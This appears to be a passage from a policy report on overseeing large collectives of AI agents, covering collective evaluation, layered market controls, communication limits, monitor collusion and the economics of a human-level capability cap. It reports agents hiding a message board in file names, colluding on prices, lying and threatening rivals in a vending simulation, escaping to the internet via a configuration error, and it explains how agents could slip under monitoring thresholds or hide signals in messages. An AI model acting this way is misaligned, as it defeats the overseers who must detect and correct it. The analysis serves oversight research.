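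Danzig thinks most people can live with this opacity. Drivers don't need to know how a gearbox works, and investors use markets that nobody can predict. But an overseer's job is to distrust the system, and he calls opacity "a powerful enemy of oversight". Governments made markets easier to oversee by requiring standard accounts and disclosures, often after a disaster. For example, the United States created its stock market regulator after the crash of 1929.

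Danzig recommends supervising AI systems more like junior officials than like equipment, because they change and meet situations that their tests did not cover. The military tests a machine against a specification, approves it, and afterwards mostly checks for wear. Officials also have to pass tests, but they then go through probation, supervision and audits, and gain responsibility only as their record improves. For a collective, this approach would mean gradually expanding what a group of instances may do and withdrawing permission when the group misbehaves.

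This is sensible, but it relies on a good record being evidence of good character. That evidence is weaker for an instance that can detect when it is being watched, and a new model has no record at all. Danzig also warns that armies and civil services built up their controls over decades or centuries, while AI will leave much less time to do so. He notes that governments invest far more in building the technology than in training the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will have to regulate it.

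AI Impacts asks whether people can control a group only by limiting how well it thinks, or whether some controls keep working as the group becomes more intelligent. If some do, operators could let the collective grow without losing control of it. ACFE's figures are slightly encouraging, since the median fraud cost organisations with fewer than 100 employees $126,000 and those with 10,000 or more $123,000. But these figures don't show how many frauds each organisation had. Large companies are also not much cleverer than small ones on any single question, so evidence from them doesn't show whether surprise audits or tip lines would still work on a group that can think of schemes its overseers could not.

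## Evaluating the collective itself

Someone who gives up Premise 4 accepts that evaluating the instances doesn't settle how the collective behaves, but can still keep the human-level cap and add evaluation of the collective. The cap remains useful because it keeps each instance's work readable and means that no instance can easily outwit its reviewers. But evaluators then need to know what to measure in a collective, and whether they can measure it before the collective causes harm.

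### What to measure

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so they suggest signs for overseers to track.

One sign of collective superintelligence would be that groups of agents routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general intelligence. When Li and colleagues studied MoltBook, they used a similar criterion, that the group must beat its best member. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, includes such a comparison on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The best single-agent set-up scored about 90.5 per cent and a team of ten instances scored 93.6 per cent. The team meets Li and colleagues' criterion, but only narrowly and on one kind of task.

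Overseers could also track the hardest task that the most capable coalition can complete, and how often a new combination of agents produces a new ability. This would resemble METR's time horizon, but for groups. The most capable coalition would be hard to find, since fifty agents can form more than two million teams of five. In practice, evaluators would test the teams that already exist and might miss a better one that the agents later find.

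The remaining sign is the pattern of communication. Overseers can draw a graph with a point for each agent and a line between any two that exchange messages. Suppose that, for weeks, 20 of the laboratory's instances use 152 of their 190 possible connections every day and rarely contact anyone else. They may be becoming what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core", or they may just be a team that the operators assigned to one job, so a dense cluster is only a reason to look more closely.

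Overseers could easily miss such a cluster too. Anderson describes how an agent in the Hugging Face attack set up a hidden message board using file names inside a compromised package manager, a system for distributing software. A graph of official messages would not have shown those links. Operators also delete, restart and copy agents, so a cluster can persist while all its members change. Tomašev and colleagues note that existing methods for finding clusters, developed for human social networks, would need extending to deal with this.

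These signs all concern ability, but a group's aims matter too. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a group as an agent when we can successfully predict what it does by assuming that its joint actions rationally pursue a goal. In Anthropic's pricing game, for example, an evaluator could compare a prediction that treats the sellers as rivals with one that treats them as branches of a single company. Both might predict high prices, so she would need to change something to tell which is right, such as raising one seller's costs. A single company would move sales to its cheaper branches, whereas a rival would try to keep its own customers. The paper used its method to measure the degree of collective agency in different voting systems, which are much simpler than a laboratory full of agents.

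### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to work in a controlled market with four layers of protection, so that one layer may catch what another misses.

The first layer is the design of the market. Suppose many agents share a database, and one of them fills it with summaries of existing entries. Every other agent must then search more text and finds the right entry less often. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents to add data, with a higher fee the more a new entry resembles verified ones. If the fee were one cent divided by the share of the entry that is new, an entirely new entry would cost one cent and one that was 95 per cent redundant would cost 20 cents. An agent with a budget would then have a reason to check the database before adding to it.

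The fee could also discourage useful repetition. If three instances independently confirm that a payment system is secure, the second and third reports repeat almost all of the first, but they make the conclusion more reliable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information.

The second layer consists of minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way to stop it and any agents it has passed work to. Suppose an instance at the bank starts forty sub-agents, and a supervisor shuts it down because it is moving money to the wrong accounts. The sub-agents may continue making the transfers. The system therefore has to track everything an agent has started or delegated, so that a stop order reaches all of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and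 colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests also giving agents a time limit, so that any the order misses will eventually stop by themselves.

Monitoring is the third layer. If the operators halt any group that sends more than 1,000 messages an hour, a group that learns the rule can send 990 and keep running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want limits that change and that agents can't see, much as companies don't know exactly what a financial auditor will examine. If the operators picked a new limit between 500 and 1,000 at random each day, a group sending 990 messages an hour would exceed it on 98 per cent of days. The group could still avoid detection by staying below 500, but this would slow its work.

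The fourth layer is outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance. Suppose a group of agents has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $10 million loss. An insurer would need to charge its owner at least $100,000 a year to break even. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, the minimum would fall to $20,000, giving the owner a reason to pay for the safeguards. Insurers could also refuse to cover agents without adequate controls. But insurers usually estimate risks from past losses, and large groups of agents have little history. Many copies of one model might also fail on the same day, which would be much harder to insure than scattered accidents.

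Some parts of this scheme are already in use. Developers routinely train individual models to behave well and test them for dangerous abilities, and many companies keep records and limit what each employee may access. Reid and colleagues say one standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, requires a log of each chain of actions. Financial markets use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too sharply, and Tomašev and colleagues say researchers are starting to explore equivalents for agents. The data fee, the search for intelligence cores and the market as a whole are still proposals. Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of them, and say many of the measures they propose are "yet to be fully developed in practice".

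The layers also need to fail independently. If each misses one harmful scheme in ten and their failures are unrelated, about one in 10,000 will get past all four. But several layers depend on the same record of what the agents did. If that record is wrong for one scheme in a hundred, and every layer then fails, about a hundred times as many will get through. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that powerful people, or the collective itself, could take control of the central systems that enforce the rules.

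### Limits on communication

Operators could instead prevent some group behaviour by restricting what instances can tell one another. This would make it harder for instances to form plans together, and reviewers could read the messages more thoroughly because there would be less to read. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing the market into sections with barriers between them. For example, an agent that runs code would have to send any request to an agent that holds private data through a slow, monitored gateway.

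The obvious restriction, a limit on the amount of data, could make the channel harder to read. Donald Hobson objected to Ngo that agents would then compress their messages until they looked like noise. A page of 3,000 characters normally takes up about 24,000 bits, but English is so predictable that the page contains only about 3,000 bits of information. Two agents with a good compression method could therefore fit about eight pages into the space of one.

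Anderson expects a similar effect from training. When developers train agents to cooperate under limits on words and turns, they reward efficient messages, which may be harder for people to read. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the messages' content and monitor scores out of the training reward, so that agents don't learn to hide things from the monitors. Agents would still be under pressure to be brief.

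Limiting the format of messages is probably better than limiting their length. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary sentences, the agent may guess the missing details and book a business-class flight from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to complete a form with fields for the departure airport and the class of travel, the agent can see that they are empty and ask. The form makes the exchange more reliable as well as easier to check.

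A form also limits how much agents can hide in it. A form with five fields that each allow 100 values can carry at most

log₂(100⁵) ≈ 33 bits

or about as much information as six words of English. The real capacity for secrets is smaller, because the fields also have to contain a plausible request. But agents that exchange 1,000 such forms a day could still pass up to 33,000 bits, about eleven pages, if they shared a code. Copies of one model might arrive at the same code without having to agree on it.

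When agents need to write in full sentences, operators can have another model rewrite each message before delivering it. Rewriting keeps the meaning but destroys many patterns hidden in the choice of words. Reid and colleagues say it blocks many secret signals but not all. For example, it would do little to remove a signal hidden in which facts the sender chose to mention.

Restricting messages between agents cannot stop them from reacting to what they see one another do. When Anthropic removed the direct channels between its seller agents, they still matched prices by watching a public price list. To prevent this, operators would also have to hide the list, but then the sellers could not compete on price.

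Restricting communication also makes a group less capable, though how much depends on the task. Anthropic's independent agents found security flaws about as efficiently as its group did in the code that both searched. Separate agents do much worse when each holds a fact that the others need, or when they share a limited resource. Less communication can also make a group more dangerous. The agents that flooded a system with 2.4 million job requests had no other means to coordinate, and Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might have helped. Some of the rival agents that fought over a program's language reached a truce by explaining their goals to one another.

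A sensible rule would be to allow only as much communication as the job needs, in the most readable form that works. Operators could allow very little for a code translation. A group working on a research strategy would need to discuss ideas that nobody had anticipated, so its messages could not be limited to forms with preset fields.

### What developers test and governments advise

In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of test of agent groups in AI developers' system cards: the team tests in the Opus 5 card, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

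For the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic used teams of five and ten equal instances that could message one another, and a separate setup where a lead instance could start any number of sub-agents. A team of five finished the web searches 5.6 times as fast as a single instance, and a team of ten only 5.9 times as fast. In another test, instances had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy that they could run but not read. A team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as one instance.

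These results, from the card's chapter on capabilities, cover accuracy, speed and cost, but not whether a team was more willing than a single instance to break rules or hide mistakes. According to the card, Anthropic's assessment of serious risks begins with tests of individual models. A group could therefore gain a dangerous ability that its members lack, and these initial tests would not detect it.

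Vending-Bench Arena is more informative about conduct. According to Anderson, after Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. The problem may have returned. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record in Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. TechRepublic notes that this simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a real business. But a test without rivals could miss this kind of problem, because an agent on its own has no truces to break.

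The Australian report goes further than the system cards in describing what a proper test would involve. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The laboratory with 30,000 instances is in the first, which is the easiest because its operators can apply any control they like.

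The report makes no policy recommendations and lets each organisation choose its own controls, but it advises operators to test the whole system as well as its components. It says they should assemble all the agents as they will be used, in an isolated copy of their working environment, and let them interact over many rounds. Operators should start with a few agents that can do little, then add agents and allow them more freedom as operators gain confidence.

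Testers should also introduce faults deliberately. At the bank, they might disconnect one agent, corrupt another's results and give a third two contradictory account balances. They would then measure whether the other agents contained the faults, recovered from them or made them worse. This would have been a good test for the simulated company in which finance's faulty summary misled every other department.

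Reid and colleagues would also test the human overseers. For example, an organisation could give its reviewers the records of a finished job and ask them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. If they can't do this for an ordinary job, they are unlikely to manage it during an emergency. The organisation could run this test now, since it requires only old records and some of the reviewers' time.

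There may be few such tests partly because few companies build such systems, and the rest have little reason to learn how to test them. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected their agents on purpose, except in programming tools where a lead agent gives subtasks to helpers.

### Whether a small test predicts a large group

The teams in the Opus 5 card had at most ten members, not counting any sub-agents, while the laboratory runs 30,000 instances. Flint and colleagues found that the group size at which the outcome of a simple naming game became certain ranged from two to about ten thousand, so a small test can miss a pattern that a large group will always show.

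Group size also mattered when Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. As the groups grew, agents completed a smaller share of the code changes they proposed, and the drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, and most were left unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mainly by keeping out of one another's files, while Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still finished most of their changes. A test with ten agents would have made the older models look much more competent than they were at 80, and results from one model would not have carried over to another.

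Testing at full size takes a lot of computing time. If each agent can be in one of ten states, a group of five has 100,000 possible combinations and a group of ten has 10 billion. Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to one another, and that the same starting point can lead to different results. Operators therefore need many runs. They would need about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a problem that occurs in one run out of a hundred. If each run used all 30,000 instances for a day, the tests would take up the whole laboratory for ten months.

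Some methods use fewer resources than testing the full collective. Flint and colleagues simulated very large groups from one agent's measured responses, but this was feasible because their agents had few choices and short memories. Evaluators can also increase the group's size step by step and watch for sudden changes in behaviour. This works well if behaviour changes gradually, but it gives false confidence if behaviour changes suddenly at a size they haven't tested. If the deployed group is larger than any they tested, its first test at that size is normal use, so operators need to be able to stop it quickly when it behaves unexpectedly.

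### Whether AI monitors would collude

People can't watch 30,000 instances by themselves, so most plans for collective-level evaluation rely on AI monitors. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs clever enough to matter would probably collude. It compares such plans to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children can play the factions against one another and pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

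The website adds that a monitor has to be clever enough to understand every trick the other AIs might use, but not so clever that people have to worry about it too. It also predicts that misaligned AIs will be most tempted to act against the plan just before it succeeds. If the AIs are helping people build a superintelligence that will always serve humanity, misaligned AIs would see the time before it is finished as their last chance to get what they want.

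The human-level cap partly answers the first of these points, since a monitor doesn't need to be a genius to understand an ordinary engineer's tricks. But the cap applies to individual instances, and a group may have tricks that none of its members could have invented. The argument also assumes that most of the AIs want something that people would refuse them. If only a few do, a conspirator takes a risk each time it approaches another instance, because most instances would report it.

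Evidence from present models is mixed. Anthropic's seller agents colluded readily, but they shared an interest in high prices and were not acting as monitors. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. By contrast, OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions, but it was reading old records, and no agent was offering it anything.

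Operators can make collusion harder. Anderson recommends monitors that are different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different family. This reduces the chance that both will go wrong for the same reason, though models from different companies still share many errors. Operators could also plant offers, in which an apparently ordinary agent asks a monitor to overlook something, and count how many the monitor reports. If a monitor reported all of 300 planted offers, it would probably accept fewer than one in a hundred offers like them. But a monitor that recognised the test could report every planted offer and still accept a real one.

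## Whether a human-level cap would survive competition

An operator has to spend time and money on full-size tests, separate monitors and limits on communication. If she caps each instance, she also gives up whatever a stronger instance would have earned. Premise 6 is that developers and states will accept these burdens even though a rival might not.

Many AI developers doubt that anyone will slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it.

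### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100. Each can afford to run either 30,000 capped instances or 3,000 stronger ones that cost ten times as much. If either developer breaks the cap, both expect to lose 60 from the risks of a system that nobody can evaluate. These figures are invented to illustrate what the choice to keep or break the cap depends on.

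The first case is a market for work that is easy to divide, such as translating old software, where each developer's share matches its output. A stronger instance does four times as much work as a capped one. A developer that breaks the cap alone does 12,000 units of work against its rival's 30,000, so it gets about 29% of the market.

Now suppose the market goes to whoever solves one hard problem, and the developers split it if both succeed. A capped instance has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem, and a stronger one has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the attempts are independent, 30,000 capped instances have a 3 per cent chance between them and 3,000 stronger ones have a 95 per cent chance. After subtracting the 60, the developers can expect:

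| | Work that is easy to divide | One hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 50 each | 3 each |
| One breaks it: the developer that breaks it | −31 | 34 |
| One breaks it: the developer that keeps it | 11 | −58 |
| Both break it | −10 each | −10 each |

When the work is easy to divide, each developer does better by keeping the cap, whatever the other does, even if neither cares about the risks. When there is one hard problem, each does better by breaking the cap, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both break the cap and get −10, although each would get 3 if they both kept it.

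Leaving the risks aside, breaking the cap is worthwhile roughly when a stronger instance's advantage over a capped one is greater than its extra cost. Here the stronger instance costs ten times as much, and its advantage is fourfold on the easily divided work and a thousandfold on the hard problem. More instances seem to substitute well for better ones on work that people can split up or check, but poorly on problems that need one very good idea. A cap is therefore easiest to keep on the first kind of work, where developers have little reason to build anything stronger.

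Real developers compete for years, so one that breaks the cap has to expect its rival to follow. Suppose two developers face a new hard problem every quarter, value each quarter's payoff at 90 per cent of the previous quarter's, and abandon the cap for good if they discover a breach. Breaking the cap earns a developer 34 a quarter until its rival responds and −10 a quarter afterwards, while keeping it earns 3 a quarter. Keeping the cap is better if the rival responds within three quarters, but not if it takes four. Whether the cap survives therefore depends heavily on how quickly developers can detect a breach. It also depends on the competition continuing, and a developer whose stronger instances quickly built still stronger ones might not have to worry about its rival's response.

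More competitors make the cap harder to keep. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will.

### Cheap specialists and safer agents

Most of the market may resemble the easily divided work, since, as Tomašev and colleagues argue, businesses often settle for cheaper models. Falling costs could make this more common. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in five years, and few companies would pay extra for a stronger model to check invoices. However, stronger models would also get cheaper, so the ratio between the two costs might not change.

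Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial work such as cyber-defence, which may strictly require the best available models. A bank attacked by criminals using uncapped instances would have reason to want them too, even if capped ones are cheaper. Armies and AI laboratories have similar reasons to want the strongest model. A cap could therefore hold for most customers and still fail, because a few buyers who need the strongest models are enough to pay for uncapped instances.

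The economic argument also supports cheap agents more than human-level ones, since a cheap specialist may still do its one job better than any person.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents may lose to equally capable unsafe ones because safety checks use computing power and take time. Suppose an unchecked agent charges $100 for a job and a checked one charges $120. The unchecked agent causes a $5,000 loss in one job out of 100, and the checked one in one job out of 500. With expected losses included, the unchecked agent costs $150 per job and the checked one $130. But a customer who can't tell them apart will choose the lower price, and the checked agent will go out of business, a problem economists call adverse selection.

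Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates, so that customers can recognise the checked agent and pay more for it. They admit that the risks of complex work are often hard to estimate in advance. A certificate also works only if the customer bears the loss. If the $5,000 loss falls on a stranger, the unchecked agent is still $20 cheaper for the customer. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also charge agents for harming others.

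### What developers have done so far

No leading developer has announced that it will cap its instances at human level, and individual models have continued to improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the calls for regulation. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

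Developers have sometimes accepted other limits. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, though the pledge didn't set a maximum level of ability. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional pledge, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is what the game predicts for a developer that expects its rival to take the market.

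In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters reported that month that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made both decisions because of how the models behaved, so neither would have stopped it from building a stronger model that behaved well. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

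The pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a loss without an agreement. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI described the pause as having a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In the repeated game, a developer in this position cannot tell whether its rival has already broken the cap.

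In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

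These measures limit when a stronger model arrives and what it may work on at first, but not how strong it can be. They are still real concessions. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market only eleven days earlier. A company seems much less likely to give up stronger models permanently than for six weeks.

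In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on oversight. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. None of these commitments limits how capable a company's models can be.

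### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's statement of 30 November comes closest to proposing a cap. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The reasoning for a human-level cap is similar, but their limit would be above human level and would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

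They want to base the thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

and a lower number is better. A model that gives two words the probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time.

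A perplexity limit would apply to the model behind each instance. Running 30,000 copies would not change the model's perplexity, so the rule would cap each instance while allowing the collective to grow, as the six-premise argument requires. But giving an instance better tools or forty sub-agents would not change the model's perplexity either. A small model trained only to break into computers might predict ordinary text badly and still be dangerous. The measured perplexity also depends on which text the testers choose and whether the developer has already trained the model on it.

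OpenAI would make the first threshold depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model. For the proposal's purposes, this may be more useful than a fixed level of ability, because instances are held at human level so that people can judge their work. Developers have not agreed on any of the thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the plan a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

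### Limits on computing power

Governments could instead limit the computing power that developers use for training. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which it presumes pose a systemic risk. A ban on training above some threshold would indirectly cap each instance's capability, but the threshold would have to keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, developers under a fixed threshold could after five years train a model that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computing power at the start.

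Restricting a developer's total computing power would affect the collective more than the instance. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power loses only

log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3

of a step in quality. But it can run only half as many copies of a given model. A defender of the human-level proposal would want the reverse, with a strict limit on each instance and plenty of room for numbers.

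Regulators would probably notice a large breach, because a big training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity in one place. They would find it harder to notice a developer that spread its training over several sites or used smuggled chips. They could also miss improvements made after training, such as better tools.

### Licences based on ability

A government could also require a licence for any model above a set level of ability. Amodei (2026) proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his proposal would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. If the threshold were human level, such a law would cap instances at that level only until their developer had adequate safeguards.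 It would not limit the number of copies unless regulators also tested groups of them.

Amodei proposes that independent testers examine the models and that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators could notice a developer that sold capped instances to customers while using stronger ones for its own research. They would have more trouble detecting a model that deliberately underperformed on tests, and they could do nothing about a developer in a country that did not require this oversight. Genewein and colleagues warn that development could move to places with weaker oversight.

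He also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. This would give people more time to find out what a model can do before it works on the next one, though it would not cap the instance or the collective. The wait might also help with the problem in the game, because a developer would have less chance to turn one breach into a permanent lead.

Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company, objects that such laws rely on regulators whom nobody has aligned, and that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would protect those laboratories from new competitors. The second objection has some force, but it applies less to a cap, which would most restrict the companies closest to exceeding it.

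### Bans and treaties

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar described its target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". Whether the ban would cover a collective depends on how the law defines superintelligent AI. If the definition applies to each model separately, a developer could run 30,000 permitted instances as one superhuman organisation, but if it applies to the whole system, the law would ban the collective superintelligence that the proposal is meant to deliver safely.

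A treaty would raise the same question and add the problem of checking other countries. Inspectors could look for large training runs, but an illegal collective might consist entirely of legal instances running in ordinary data centres. They would have to find out how much computing power one project was using and what its instances could do together. Tomašev and colleagues say that international agreements may need ways to verify compliance, and that no country should become a safe haven for misaligned agents.

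They also propose limiting the collective directly. Automatic monitors in an agent market would look for groups that take over too much computing power, create new agents unusually fast or suddenly do much better on tests. The market could then isolate such a group and restrict its resources. Human-level instances would be restricted only when a group of them grew too powerful. But this would work only inside a market with a central authority, and it would reduce the ability that gives developers a reason to build a collective.

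### Pressure between countries

Genewein and colleagues treat deliberate slowdown as a possible obstacle to superintelligence, but they think economic and political pressure and international rivalry may override it, especially without effective global enforcement. This is partly because states that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence. They consider worldwide regulation an elusive and perhaps unrealistic aim.

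ChinaTalk is more hopeful about a slowdown by the United States alone. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to learn from and slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for starting with domestic rules and expanding them into an international agreement.

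This argument supports a delay fairly well, but a permanent cap less well. If American laboratories stopped at human level, a Chinese laboratory working alone could still catch up, perhaps a year or two later, and would then have to decide whether to stop too. Lifland and colleagues also define pacing in terms of when developers build AI above a certain level, so it doesn't require them to stop there for good.

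Genewein and colleagues think a visible disaster or near miss could make further scaling politically, legally or commercially impossible. However, a government might respond by limiting how many agents can work together, while leaving developers free to make each agent stronger. This could happen after a worse attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the most alarming thing was how many agents worked together.
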